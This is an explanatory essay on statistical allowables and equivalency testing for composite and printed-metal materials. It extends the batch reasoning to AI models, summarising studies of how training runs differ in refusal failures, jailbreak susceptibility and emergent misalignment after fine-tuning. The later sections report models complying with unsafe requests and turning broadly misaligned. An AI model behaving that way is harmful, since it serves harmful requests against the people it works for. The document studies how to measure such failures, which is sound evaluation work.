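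In another example from the handbook, the batches clearly fail the test. The 31 tensile results from six batches give a statistic of 2.45, above the critical value of 1.56. The ANOVA calculation then gives a B-basis value of 272, from a mean of 316. Ignoring the batches would have given 287, which is about 5% too high.

With only three batches, ANOVA can give values too low to be useful. One of the laminates that Chavez-Salas analysed had a mean hot, wet compression strength of 53.4 ksi, but its B-basis value from ANOVA was 36.8 ksi. He calls such values estimates when they come from fewer than five batches, and NCAMP doesn't recommend them for design. The low value is still reasonable, because three batches give little information about the next one.

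### Why more coupons don't make up for too few batches

A formula that MIL-HDBK-17-1F offers for planning tests makes the limit plain. Suppose the laboratory tests J coupons from each batch, and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same batch. ρ is 0 if batches don't differ and 1 if all the coupons in a batch are identical. Turned round, the formula gives the number of independent results that the coupons are worth:

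effective number = total coupons / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

The handbook suggests assuming a ρ of one-half when planning. Eighteen coupons from three batches are then worth about five independent results. A thousand coupons from each of the three batches would be worth six. Testing one coupon from each of 18 batches would give the full 18.

As J grows, the effective number approaches the number of batches divided by ρ, and further testing on the same batches cannot raise it above that limit. The handbook therefore recommends spreading a fixed number of coupons over as many batches as possible. It acknowledges that a new batch costs far more than a few extra coupons from an old one, which is why programmes in practice stop at three or five batches. It describes substituting extra panels for extra batches as reasonable when separately cured panels from one batch vary as much as panels from different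 batches.

Panels also complicate the calculation, because the ANOVA model accounts for only one kind of group. When each batch's coupons come from a different panel, the analyst can't tell a weak batch from a bad cure, and the estimate of the variation between batches includes both. The resulting allowable may be lower than it needs to be.

### Scatter that is too low to believe

None of these methods can detect variation that is missing from the sample, for example because a supplier made all three batches within a few weeks. NCAMP therefore raises low coefficients of variation by the rule described in the previous section.

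For the room-temperature coupons alone, the rule lowers the B-basis value from 90.5 to 86.6 ksi. The milder correction suggested in the 2001 procedure, which raises any coefficient of variation below 4% to 4%, would have made almost no difference here. Chavez-Salas advises caution with any B-basis value that is 90% or more of the mean, because it implies unusually low scatter. The uncorrected 90.5 ksi is above that threshold, at 92% of the mean.

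His 2023 report gives allowables with and without the correction, and NCAMP recommends the corrected ones where available. A company that prefers the uncorrected value should also calculate the limits in its purchasing specification from the uncorrected scatter, so that the limits on incoming material still match the allowable that depends on them.

Sometimes the correction raises an allowable. One set of coupons, each with a bolt through a hole, had a mean tensile strength of 55.6 ksi in the cold. Its B-basis value was 44.5 ksi with the measured scatter and 49.8 ksi with the larger, corrected scatter. The increase probably comes from the test for differences between batches. The correction widens the scatter within each batch but doesn't change the batch averages, so the differences between averages become smaller relative to the scatter. Batches that failed the test can then pass, and the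 analyst no longer has to use ANOVA with its large T. NCAMP recommends the 49.8 ksi. That is defensible if the scatter within batches was small only because the material was made so quickly, but if the batches really do differ, the higher value doesn't account for the difference.

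## How is a changed process or a new manufacturer shown to give the same material?

An allowable applies to the material in the original coupons and to later material from the same population. Keeping later material in that population takes effort, because suppliers move production lines, aircraft companies buy new ovens, and a company may want to use a strength value that another company paid to establish. For composites, a set of documents limits what may change. A small test programme, called an equivalency test, then compares material from a changed process or a new manufacturer with the original qualification data.

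### What the specifications fix

NCAMP ties its allowables to three documents, which Ng and Tomblin describe:

- The material specification covers the prepreg that an aircraft company buys. It sets limits on the prepreg's properties and names the approved product, its manufacturer and the manufacturer's address. For carbon fibre it may even name the production line.
- The process specification covers how a fabricator turns prepreg into test panels, including the tooling, the vacuum bag and the cure cycle. It leaves out much of what a factory needs for real parts, such as how to splice layers and how to qualify workers, so companies add their own instructions.
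- The process control document is the supplier's recipe for making the prepreg. The supplier has to put it under revision control before making any qualification material, and aircraft companies audit the supplier.

Most of the limits in the material specification are blank when a qualification programme starts. NCAMP fills them in from the coupon test results, so the allowable and the limits on future deliveries come from the same data. It sets each limit so that unchanged material would fail it about 1% of the time.

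A buyer who departs from the material specification may get a material with different properties, and the allowables may then be invalid. Departures from the process specification are common, especially for parts with complicated shapes, but the company has to justify them by analysis or testing.

A fabricator can follow the process specification and still get a different strength, because the material isn't finished until the fabricator cures it. Ng and Tomblin give the example of a company in Denver that uses data from panels cured at sea level. Materials that cure without an autoclave may be sensitive to altitude, so the company's equivalency test has to check for that effect.

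### What the test saves

Aircraft companies used to qualify each composite themselves and keep the results private. So several companies could pay to test the same material, each under its own specification, while the FAA oversaw every programme. NASA began a shared database for small aircraft in 1995 and set up NCAMP in 2005 to extend the approach to the whole industry.

A company that wants to use NCAMP's data must show that it can reproduce the original properties. Ng and Tomblin say this often costs about 10% to 15% as much as a new qualification and allowables programme. They run the database and give no cost data to support the figure, but a large saving is plausible because the company needs only one batch and can reuse the specifications.

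FAA's *Acceptance Guidance on Material Procurement and Process Specifications for Polymer Matrix Composite* (2003) recommends the test for new users, as well as for continued surveillance of a material, minor changes, and final adjustments to a specification for a particular application.

### How the equivalency test works

In the 2001 plan by Tomblin and colleagues, the fabricator makes panels from one batch of prepreg in at least two separate cure cycles. For each strength in each condition, the laboratory typically tests four coupons from each cycle, or eight in total. Each stiffness needs only four coupons. The plan covers only two conditions, room temperature and hot-wet, and needs about 100 coupons, compared with at least 290 in the smaller qualification plan.

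The laboratory also checks the prepreg's chemistry, partly by comparing its infrared spectrum with that of the original material. Every peak in the original spectrum must appear in the new one. An extra peak may indicate contamination or a wrong ingredient, and the company should reject the material unless the change was intentional.

For strength, the new coupons have to meet two limits. With eight coupons these are

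lowest acceptable mean = x̄ − 0.679 × s

lowest acceptable single result = x̄ − 2.700 × s

where x̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the original coupons. The original room-temperature compression results from the earlier sections had a mean of 98.19 ksi and a standard deviation of 3.88 ksi. The new coupons must therefore average at least 95.56 ksi, and none may break below 87.71 ksi.

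Tomblin and colleagues take the two factors from a table, but a short calculation shows where they come from. The mean of eight coupons has a standard deviation of s/√8, or 0.354s, so a drop of 0.679s is 1.92 standard deviations of the mean. If the new material is identical to the old, its mean falls that low 2.7% of the time. A single coupon falls 2.7 standard deviations below the mean only 0.35% of the time, but the chance that at least one of eight does is also 2.7%. Some samples would fail both limits, so the total chance of rejecting identical material is about 5%.

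The limit on the mean guards against a general loss of strength. Engineers at various companies consider the limit on the lowest result an important indicator of bad material. Tomblin and colleagues say they don't know its actual purpose, but they interpret it as a rough check on scatter. A proper test of the standard deviation would need about 20 coupons or more.

They also give an example of a failure, with nine coupons of a woven carbon-fibre material tested hot and wet. The original mean was 58.8 ksi, and the limits for nine coupons were 55.8 ksi for the mean and 46.3 ksi for the lowest result. The weakest new coupon broke at 47.4 ksi, which was above its limit, but the mean was only 51.8 ksi. The material failed because it had to meet both limits. The coupons from the first cure cycle averaged 49.4 ksi and those from the second 53.6 ksi. Both averages were below the limit for the mean,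 but they also differed by more than 4 ksi. The test does not account for this difference because it treats the nine coupons as independent.

A new material can fail the stiffness test by being too stiff or not stiff enough, since a part that is too stiff draws load away from its neighbours. The laboratory divides the difference between the new and old means by the estimated standard error of that difference. In one example, four new coupons averaged 7.83 million pounds per square inch and six original ones averaged 7.51 million. The difference was 1.90 standard errors, within the limit of 2.31 for samples of that size, so the material passed.

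### Minor and major changes

Tomblin and colleagues restrict the method to minor changes and list examples of what falls inside and outside it:

| Change | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Same material and process at another site or another company | Equivalency test |
| Higher cure pressure or vacuum, including a move from oven to autoclave | Equivalency test |
| Different hold time or heating rate during cure | Equivalency test |
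| Stickier prepreg | Equivalency test, possibly with further tests |
| Lower cure pressure or vacuum | Generally not allowed |
| New fibre or new resin | Outside the method |
| Different weave, or different size of fibre bundle | Outside the method |
| Significant change in resin content, or a new type of fibre coating | Outside the method |

Raising the pressure is acceptable but lowering it generally isn't, presumably because pressure squeezes out the voids that weaken a laminate. A stickier prepreg may give off more vapour as it cures, which can leave voids and lower the temperature at which the resin softens. Even when the supplier intends a change as an improvement, every approved aircraft company may have to repeat the equivalency test, because the new version has to suit each company's own process.

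The method isn't valid for major changes because it tests so little. The equivalency test leaves out the cold coupons, the hot and dry coupons and the check on the effect of fluids that the original qualification included. If the fibre and resin are the same as before, a material that matches at room temperature and when hot and wet will probably match in the other conditions too. A new resin could match in those two conditions and still be brittle in the cold.

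A company that wants to use a different material as a substitute therefore needs a full set of qualification data for it. Engineers compare this data with the existing material's, usually with the FAA involved. The stiffnesses have to be almost identical, and the substitute's strengths and allowables have to be equal to the existing material's or slightly higher. The small test becomes useful only after the substitute meets these requirements, and it compares the company's panels with the substitute's own original data.

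### What a pass shows

The calculation assumes that the two materials are the same, and it rejects that assumption only when the new results would be surprising if it were true. A pass means that eight coupons didn't give strong evidence of a difference, and eight may be too few to detect one.

The same arithmetic gives the chance of detecting a real drop with the limit on the mean. The table treats the original mean and standard deviation as exact. Its last column assumes an independent retest, with rejection only if both tests fail.

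| True drop in mean strength | Detected in one test | Detected when the retest must also fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0.1% |
| Half a standard deviation (1.9 ksi) | 31% | 9% |
| One standard deviation (3.9 ksi) | 82% | 67% |
| One and a half standard deviations (5.8 ksi) | 99% | 98% |

The limit on the lowest result raises these figures slightly. By itself it would detect a drop of half a standard deviation 11% of the time, and many of those samples would also fail on the mean.

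The procedure allows one retest for each property. Ng and Tomblin note that this reduces the chance of rejecting a good property from 5% to 0.25%, which protects the manufacturer. The retest also raises the chance that a material weaker by one standard deviation will pass, from 18% to 33%.

Whether such a drop matters depends on how much margin the allowable leaves. The room-temperature coupons alone gave a B-basis value of 90.5 ksi, about two standard deviations below their mean. If that mean and standard deviation were exactly right, a drop of half a standard deviation would put 7% of the new material below the B-basis value, still within the 10% that the value permits. A drop of a full standard deviation would put 16% below it. With the lower, pooled value of 87.0 ksi, the share below would stay within 10% after either drop. But analysts set an allowable low because the original coupons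 may have been unusually strong. If they were, the margin for a weaker process is smaller, and nobody can tell from the data how much is left.

Tomblin and colleagues call the usual definition of the risk of accepting a weaker material misleading, because the probability is highest when the new mean is only slightly lower, which is also when the mistake matters least. That is a fair objection to quoting a single probability, but a manufacturer could first decide how large a drop would matter and then calculate the chance of missing it. Tomblin and colleagues also recommend testing more than the minimum number of coupons. A test with thirty coupons would detect a drop of half a standard deviation 79% of the time.

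Testing more coupons would not make up for testing only one batch. Tomblin and colleagues say their criteria apply only if the variation between batches is insignificant. In the original room-temperature data, the third batch averaged 95.2 ksi. Eight coupons with that average would fail the equivalency test, even though that batch helped set the limit. A process that has become worse could also pass if the tested batch happened to be strong.

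A change of laboratory can also hide a drop in strength. If the new laboratory prepares and tests coupons more skilfully than the first, its results will be higher, and the gain may offset a real loss of strength in the material. Tomblin and colleagues therefore want the original preparation and testing procedures documented and followed.

### Many properties at once

An equivalency programme compares dozens of properties, and each test has a 5% chance of failing even if the material has not changed. With 25 independent tests, the chance of at least one such failure is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%. A rule that every test must pass would reject most good materials, so engineers have to tolerate some failures and judge which ones matter.

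*LH cure cycle compared to MH cure cycle* (Clarkson, 2019) compares panels of an NCAMP carbon-fibre fabric made with a changed cure cycle with the original qualification panels. Of the forty comparisons with enough coupons, ten failed. Identical materials would have produced two failures on average, and ten or more only 0.002% of the time. Some results came from the same coupons, so the tests weren't fully independent and the true probability is probably higher, but ten failures are still hard to put down to chance.

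Six of the ten failures concerned stiffness, and in five of those the new panels were too stiff. The other four concerned strength. Clarkson's report gives the size of each failure as the distance beyond the limit. Seven were between 0.2% and 3.2%. The largest, at 8.6%, was in the tensile strength of hot, wet coupons along the fabric's main direction, and it counts as "mild to moderate" on NCAMP's scale.

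That label understates the loss. The mean fell 12%, from 128.7 to 112.8 ksi, but the scale measures only the part of the drop beyond the limit. The 18 original coupons would give a B-basis value of about 113.4 ksi by the normal-distribution formula, even with NCAMP's correction for low scatter. The new cycle's mean was therefore below the strength that 90% of the material should exceed. An aircraft maker who needed that strength at that temperature could not reasonably use the old allowable, however well the other 39 comparisons had gone.

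NCAMP leaves it to the manufacturer or the certifying agency to decide whether the two cycles are equivalent overall. They have to weigh how many tests failed, how badly, and whether the failures form a pattern. Clarkson notes that five or more failures in 40 independent tests would justify calling the materials different with 95% confidence, and that if the failure rate is well above 5%, equivalence shouldn't be assumed and some retesting is justified. The acceptable difference may depend on the part.

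Another cure cycle for the same fabric did no better. *M cure cycle compared to MH cure cycle* (Clarkson, 2019) reports nine failures in 27 comparisons, and identical materials would do that badly only 0.0004% of the time. Six of the nine failures were in the same properties and conditions as in the other study. Both studies used the same original data, so the original panels may have been unusual in those properties, or both new cycles may have changed the material in similar ways. The test can't separate these explanations because it measures the difference between two samples without showing which one is unrepresentative.

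The ten and nine failures remained after NCAMP had loosened the limits. When NCAMP has corrected an allowable for unrealistically low scatter, it may use the same larger scatter in the equivalency test. For the room-temperature compression data, this would lower the limit on the mean from 95.56 to 94.19 ksi, and the test would detect a drop of 3.9 ksi slightly less than half the time. Using the larger scatter in both calculations is consistent, since the lower allowable leaves more room for a weaker process, but it makes a pass even weaker evidence that the materials are the same.

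These two studies may not be typical. Ng and Tomblin say that NCAMP usually treats equivalency reports as the customer's proprietary documents, so outsiders can't easily learn how often companies pass.

### Putting the burden of proof on sameness

A different test, called a non-inferiority test, would start from the assumption that the new material is weaker by an amount that matters. The material would pass only if the results made that assumption implausible. Before testing, the manufacturer would have to set that amount, called the margin, at the largest drop in mean strength that the design can tolerate.

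Suppose the margin is one standard deviation, or 3.88 ksi, in the room-temperature example. A material that had dropped by exactly that much would have a mean of 94.31 ksi. For such a material to pass no more than 5% of the time, the mean of eight coupons has to exceed

98.19 − 3.88 + 1.645 × 3.88/√8 = 96.57 ksi

This limit is only 1 ksi above the one in the usual test, but a pass now shows with 95% confidence that the mean has dropped by less than 3.88 ksi. The higher limit would also reject an identical material more often, 12% of the time instead of 3% under the usual limit on the mean.

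Eight coupons are too few for a stricter margin. With a margin of half a standard deviation, the new mean would have to exceed 98.51 ksi, which is higher than the original mean, and an identical material would fail 59% of the time. The laboratory would need about 35 coupons to give an identical material a 90% chance of passing. A real programme would need more, because these figures treat the original mean and standard deviation as exact.

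In the usual test, a company that tests fewer coupons also finds it easier to be declared equivalent, because a small sample loosens the limit. With only two coupons, the mean could be as low as 93.12 ksi and still pass. The minimum of eight coupons exists to prevent this. A non-inferiority test gives the company a reason to test more, because with few coupons it would have trouble passing even if its material were perfect. Developers face the same choice between tests when they compare an updated AI model with its predecessor.

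The usual test is still a reasonable part of the composite system, because the eight coupons are only part of the evidence that the material is the same. The fabricator has also bought a controlled material, followed a known process and checked the chemistry, and engineers have already ruled out major changes. The test is meant to catch problems that occur despite these controls. It would be much weaker evidence if the manufacturer knew nothing else about the material.

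### Checking every delivery

Equivalency testing evaluates a known change, while acceptance testing looks for unplanned changes in the prepreg arriving at the factory, when the material and process are supposed to match the approved ones. Acceptance testing is smaller and more lenient. Tomblin and colleagues recommend three to five coupons for the strengths it checks, and the panels can share one cure cycle. They set the chance of rejecting a good property at 1%, or 0.01% with a retest, because a factory that receives prepreg all year would otherwise keep rejecting good material.

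Larger deliveries get more tests. A factory might run one test for up to ten rolls and four for 61 to 90 rolls, taking samples from the first and last rolls and some in between. Workers look for visible defects, such as wrinkles and broken fibres, when they cut the material, because unrolling every roll to inspect it would be impractical. As good deliveries accumulate, the aircraft company can leave more of the testing to the supplier, but someone still has to verify the properties every year.

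A single delivery test has little power. With five coupons, the limit on the mean would detect a drop of one standard deviation 38% of the time, and with three coupons, 21% of the time. But if the drop lasts, each delivery is another chance to detect it. With five coupons per delivery, the chance of at least one initial failure in five deliveries is about 90%. The factory loses much of this advantage if it treats every failure as a stray result and retests, so it also needs to track results over time.

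Tomblin and colleagues want separate acceptance limits for each material, even when several materials share a specification and its allowables. Companies have often based the limits on the weakest approved material. A stronger material could then lose a good deal of its strength and still pass every test, even though the loss might mean the supplier's process was out of control.

### Metals whose strength depends on the machine

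A buyer of ordinary aluminium sheet doesn't need an equivalency test to use the handbook's A-basis and B-basis values. In its draft policy on the metals handbook, PS-AIR-600-20-05, the FAA attributes this to a "widely held consensus" that industry understands and controls the specifications, production processes and test practices for conventional metals well enough. Decades of production support that view, although large differences between mills would weaken it.

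3D-printed metal is more like a composite, because the company that makes the part also makes the material. A printer melts powder or wire a little at a time, and the metal gets its final structure as it cools. The FAA warns that strength can vary significantly between manufacturers, facilities and machines, including two machines of the same model. Therefore, neither specifying the powder nor requiring a particular printer model can ensure the strength of the part.

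The handbook's second volume, which Battelle introduced in 2024, uses separate letters for the design values of such materials. C-basis values are meant to meet the 99% requirement for A-basis values, and D-basis values the 90% requirement for B-basis values. The 2024 edition of that volume contained no strength values, but the FAA expected later revisions to add them.

The letters indicate how much more a user has to do. To make what the draft policy calls a "further showing", applicants have to qualify their manufacturing processes and provide test data or other evidence that the published values apply to their own material. They may use a limited test programme if it includes enough tests to show that their machines, processes and procedures give equivalent strength. They also have to show that the process is stable and conforms to its specifications. If they later change a key process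 variable, meaning any aspect of manufacturing that may affect whether the product meets its requirements, they may have to test again.

An applicant can therefore use a C-basis value from someone else's printers as a target, but has to run tests to show that material from its own machines meets it. This could still save most of the cost of a full programme, because a few coupons may be enough to check a value that would take hundreds to establish.

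The draft policy doesn't set the number of coupons, the size of the difference they must detect, or which side bears the burden of proof. The FAA notes that the handbook gives only limited background on further showing and no specific method, so applicants must propose their own method and criteria. An applicant who copied the composite test but used fewer coupons would get looser limits and a better chance of passing. To judge such a proposal, the FAA would need to know how large a loss of strength the test could miss.

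## What is the population when the thing tested is a trained model?

A strength value for printed metal applies more narrowly than one for aluminium sheet, because the FAA doesn't assume that two printers make the same metal. Developers of AI models first have to decide what a published figure should cover. Suppose a company tests a chatbot and finds that it gives unacceptable answers to 2% of prompts. The 2% could describe that chatbot, any chatbot the company might train in the same way, or the company's chatbots in general. The two wider claims need results from more models.

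### Three possible populations

The narrowest population is the set of responses that one fixed model would give to inputs from a stated distribution, such as the requests customers send in a month. Each response corresponds to a coupon, and testing can support a claim such as "this model fails on at most 3% of these requests, with 95% confidence". Prompts built from one template correspond to a batch. They tend to fail together, so twenty of them provide less information than twenty independent prompts.

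A wider population is all the models that one training recipe would yield over many runs. Each model is one item, and its failure rate takes the place of a coupon's strength. A high failure rate is bad, so the tolerance bound must be an upper bound. The equivalent of a B-basis value would be a failure rate that, with 95% confidence, at least 90% of the recipe's models do not exceed.

The training run is the equivalent of a batch in this population. Developers usually pretrain a language model on a huge amount of text, then post-train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They can post-train the same pretrained model several times, much as a fabricator can cure several panels from one batch of prepreg. The resulting models are separate items, but they all share the effects of that pretraining run.

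The widest population is every model in a class or from one maker. Handbook values for metals apply about this widely, since they cover an alloy from any mill. A claim about this population would let a developer rely on tests of models trained from other recipes, and each recipe would count as a batch. Two products that share a pretraining run would belong to the same batch even if the company sold them under different names. But developers change their recipes to make better models, while an alloy's specification stays the same for years, so last year's recipes aren't a fair sample of next year's.

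### Every copy has the same weights

In a fleet of a thousand aircraft, each has a different piece of alloy in any given place. If 1% of the alloy is weaker than its A-basis value, about ten aircraft have a weak piece there, and the manufacturer can count on nearly all the fleet being sound. Suppose that 1% of the models from a training recipe have a failure rate above the published bound. If a developer trains one model and deploys a thousand copies, there is a 99% chance that no copies exceed the bound and a 1% chance that all of them do. The expected number of bad copies is also ten, but the whole deployment depends on the result of one training run.

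Redundancy is also less effective when a developer uses one copy of a model to check another's answers, because both copies have the same weaknesses and are likely to fail together.

Identical copies also have advantages, since evidence about one applies to all of them and failure reports from a million users all concern the same object. A developer who fixes a defect can replace the weights everywhere, which is much easier than replacing a wing spar. Some scatter remains because models usually generate text partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and fulfil it the next time. This scatter is between responses rather than between copies, and adding copies does not average out a defect in the weights.

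### Does testing the released model settle the matter?

Section 25.613(e) of the FAA's rules allows premium selection, in which the manufacturer tests a specimen of the item it will use and so doesn't need to know how strong other items are. In its 2003 advisory circular, the FAA adds that the design drawing should specify the test procedures and acceptance criteria, and that testing should account for material properties that depend on direction.

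The same reasoning applies to a developer who tests the model it is about to release. If the safety case concerns only that model, and only inputs like those in the test, the population of training runs is irrelevant. Other runs of the recipe might have produced worse models, but nobody will use those models.

Other training runs matter once a developer wants to test less. A developer that reuses evidence from its last model for the next one is making a claim about runs it hasn't tested. Even updating the released model creates weights that the original test didn't cover.

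The other models a recipe could produce also matter for inputs unlike those in the test. Premium selection covers only the property the manufacturer measures, and a good result in tension doesn't show that an item is strong in compression. Similarly, if a recipe yields models with the same test score that behave differently on other inputs, the score doesn't show how any one of them will behave on those inputs. Such variation between runs is a warning even to a developer who will release only one model.

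Training several models and releasing the best one is another form of selection, but it helps only if the models really differ. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 separate runs in which BERT, an early Google language model, was fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower task). The error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but most of that was chance in the choice of test questions, and the estimated true standard deviation was 0.21 points. The 15% of runs that did best on one set of questions beat the average by only 0.09% on another set. A larger version of BERT had a true standard deviation of 2.08 points, so picking a good run would have helped more.

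### Why more prompts don't replace more runs

The composites handbook's model of scatter between and within batches also works for training runs. If a developer tests m runs on n fresh prompts each, the average failure rate has

variance = B/m + W/(m × n)

B is the variance of the true failure rate across runs. W is the variance of a single pass-or-fail result within a run, which is close to p(1 − p) for a failure rate p.

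In an invented example, a recipe's models fail on 2% of prompts on average, with a standard deviation of one percentage point between runs. W is then about 0.0195. The table gives the standard errors, in percentage points, for an estimate of the recipe's average failure rate.

| Runs | Prompts per run | Error from prompts | Error from runs | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
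| 1 | 10,000 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Testing the same model on 100,000 prompts instead of 1,000 hardly changes the total error. Spreading 10,000 prompts over models from ten training runs cuts the error by about two-thirds compared with using them all on a model from one run.

A developer with a single run is worse off than the table suggests. The example assumes an error of 1.00 from runs, but the developer could not estimate that error, because one run is not enough to estimate a standard deviation between runs. With 100,000 results from that run, the developer could report a failure rate with an error of 0.04 points. That error would be right for the tested model but would not show how far the next run might differ.

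### Early studies of repeated training

The size of B for real models has to be measured, and the first detailed measurements came from models that are now obsolete. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layer. On new examples of the same kind as the training data, every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

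McCoy and colleagues then used sentences designed to defeat shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words, which is wrong when the subject and object are swapped. On those sentences, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points. The normal-distribution formula for a sample of 100 would give a T90 of −7% accuracy, so the formula is useless here.

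The scatter was large only for some kinds of sentence. On passive sentences where the same shortcut fails, every model scored between 0% and 4%. A training recipe can therefore produce models that all do badly on one kind of test but vary widely on another.

The 100 models also seem to form two groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes one group that used grammar with some success and another that failed badly because it more or less ignored word order. According to follow-up work it cites, training had led the two groups to separate regions of the possible weights.

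D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found similar behaviour in other kinds of model. They call a training process underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The process then has no way to choose among them, even if they behave very differently elsewhere. In one of their experiments, they trained an image classifier 50 times with different random seeds:

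| Images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness altered | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

A model's accuracy on standard images predicted little about its accuracy on the altered ones. In another experiment, ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a type of camera missing from their training data than on the standard test. Only 287 images came from that type of camera, which adds noise, but D'Amour and colleagues concluded that sample size didn't easily explain the larger differences.

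These BERT and eye-disease models shared a pretrained starting point within each experiment. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) repeated BERT's pretraining itself 25 times. They distinguish a claim about one trained model, which they call an artifact, from a claim about the procedure that made it. On a test of which person a pronoun refers to, the accuracy of models built on the 25 runs was fairly steady at 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points. On the same test, the correlation between the real share of women in each occupation and the models' treatment of men and women ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Later training caused some of that spread, but the pretraining run contributed a lot.

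Researchers usually give every run the same test questions, so an unlucky set of questions shifts all the results together, and adding runs doesn't remove that error. Sellam and colleagues handle this by resampling both the runs and the questions. When they compared two methods of reducing gender bias, the probability of seeing the observed improvement by chance was 0.5% allowing only for variation between runs, 5.3% allowing only for the choice of occupations in the test, and 13.2% allowing for both, so the improvement could easily have been luck.

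### Average scores and individual answers

More recent work has repeated the pretraining of models that, like current chatbots, generate text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Average accuracy was generally consistent between runs of the same size. Only two of the fifty runs were outliers, both at the largest size and with sudden spikes in training error.

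A developer would notice such spikes and might restart the run. If so, these failed runs don't belong in the population of models that could be released. As with doubtful areas of a composite panel, leaving them out of the data is defensible only if the developer would also reject such runs when training a model for release.

Runs with similar averages also gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often two runs chose the same answers, on a scale where 0 means no more often than chance and 1 means always. Agreement settled at around 0.5. Two models could therefore have the same failure rate but fail on different inputs.

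Sometimes even the averages split into clusters. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) replaced the last attention layer and output layer of a small language model with random weights and retrained it, 80 times for each mixture of training data. With one mixture, some models scored near 0% on a multiple-choice test because they hadn't learned the answer format, while others reached 25% or more. Training error followed a single smooth curve across all 80 runs, so the split could not be seen in it.

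When runs fall into two clusters, a small sample can miss the bad one. If 5% of a recipe's runs ended up in a bad cluster, a developer who trained ten models would have a 60% chance of seeing no bad ones. The good runs would show little scatter, and a bound calculated from a normal distribution would look excellent. It might be a valid T90, because 95% of the models would meet it, but it would not show how bad the other 5% were. Zhao and colleagues chose abilities that models tend to learn either well or hardly at all, so their results show that clusters can occur, but not how common they are for behaviour that matters to safety.

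### Safety behaviour across runs

Several studies have measured refusals or harmful answers directly. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on harmless data, with five random seeds for each combination of model and data. They sent each model 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning always made the models comply more often, but the amount varied. In the most extreme case, a model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Repeated tests of a single model also gave different results, so the seed may not account for the whole gap.

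Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure computer code, also starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports tests for it on twelve open-source models, eleven of them with two fine-tuning seeds. It classes three models as inconsistent because the effect was statistically significant with only one seed. That overstates the disagreement, since the effect went in the same direction with both seeds in all three cases. The size of the effect did vary between seeds. For one model with 70 billion parameters, it was 0.99 points on the alignment score with one seed and 2.06 with the other.

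Some of this variation may come from testing too few responses. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), the learning schedule seemed to make little difference to models' misalignment scores once the training error was the same, and the largest difference between schedules shrank as more responses were evaluated. The experiment didn't vary the pretraining, so it doesn't show how much separately pretrained models would differ.

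*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) comes closest to a batch study of safety. Chang, Kuo and colleagues pretrained a one-billion-parameter model three times on each of 25 data recipes (different selections of pretraining text). They then gave every pretrained model the same safety training with two different seeds, which made 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. These prompts wrap a harmful request in text meant to get around the model's refusal.

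The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance between models in their average rate of failing to refuse, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. These shares are rough, since the 95% interval for the pretraining run goes from 16% to 59%. Within a recipe, single models typically differed from the recipe's average by 3.44 percentage points. Averaging three pretraining runs reduced this error to 1.99 points, which is 3.44/√3, as the variance formula predicts. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, they ranked them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time.

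Those figures allow a rough estimate of how far a published bound would be above the measured average. With three runs, the tolerance factor for T90 is 6.16, so the gap would typically be about 21 points. With ten runs, the factor is 2.36 and the gap would be about 8 points. With unlimited runs, it would be 4.4 points.

Chang and colleagues also compared models' failure rates prompt by prompt. The correlation was 0.984 for two models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 for separate runs on the same data, and 0.779 for runs on different data. Repeating a run with the same seed didn't reproduce the original model, because small differences in how the processors carry out the arithmetic build up during training. Models from such repeats had a correlation of 0.844. Each pretraining run is therefore a separate batch, even if it uses the same seed as another.

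Given these correlations, separate runs still have a lot in common. On the 10% of prompts that worked best against one model, a model from another run of the same recipe failed 93% as often, and a model trained on different data failed 92% as often. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to apply evidence from one model to another, but it also means that a separately trained model would be a poor backup against the prompts that matter most.

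The absolute failure rates in this study are much less certain. The program that judged the answers missed many refusals and gave an average failure rate of 53%, while a correction based on human checks gave 28%. The difference between shared and separate pretraining runs also appeared when people labelled the answers from four models, so the program's errors are unlikely to explain it.

### Can cheaper runs stand in for expensive ones?

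The main argument against sampling a population of large models is cost. Chang and colleagues stopped at one billion parameters for this reason. They cite an earlier set of ten training runs of a seven-billion-parameter model, each of which took about 15,000 A100 GPU-hours. A distribution-free T90 needs 29 runs, or about 435,000 GPU-hours at that size, and leading models are far larger. A company that could afford 29 full training runs would probably rather spend the money on one better model.

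The alternative is to measure the scatter in small models and assume that large ones behave similarly. Some evidence supports this assumption. Chang and colleagues found that separate pretraining runs lowered the prompt-by-prompt correlation by similar amounts at 150 million, 300 million and one billion parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues found that models' representations of language developed similarly at different sizes, and they suggest that trends in smaller models reliably predict those in larger ones.

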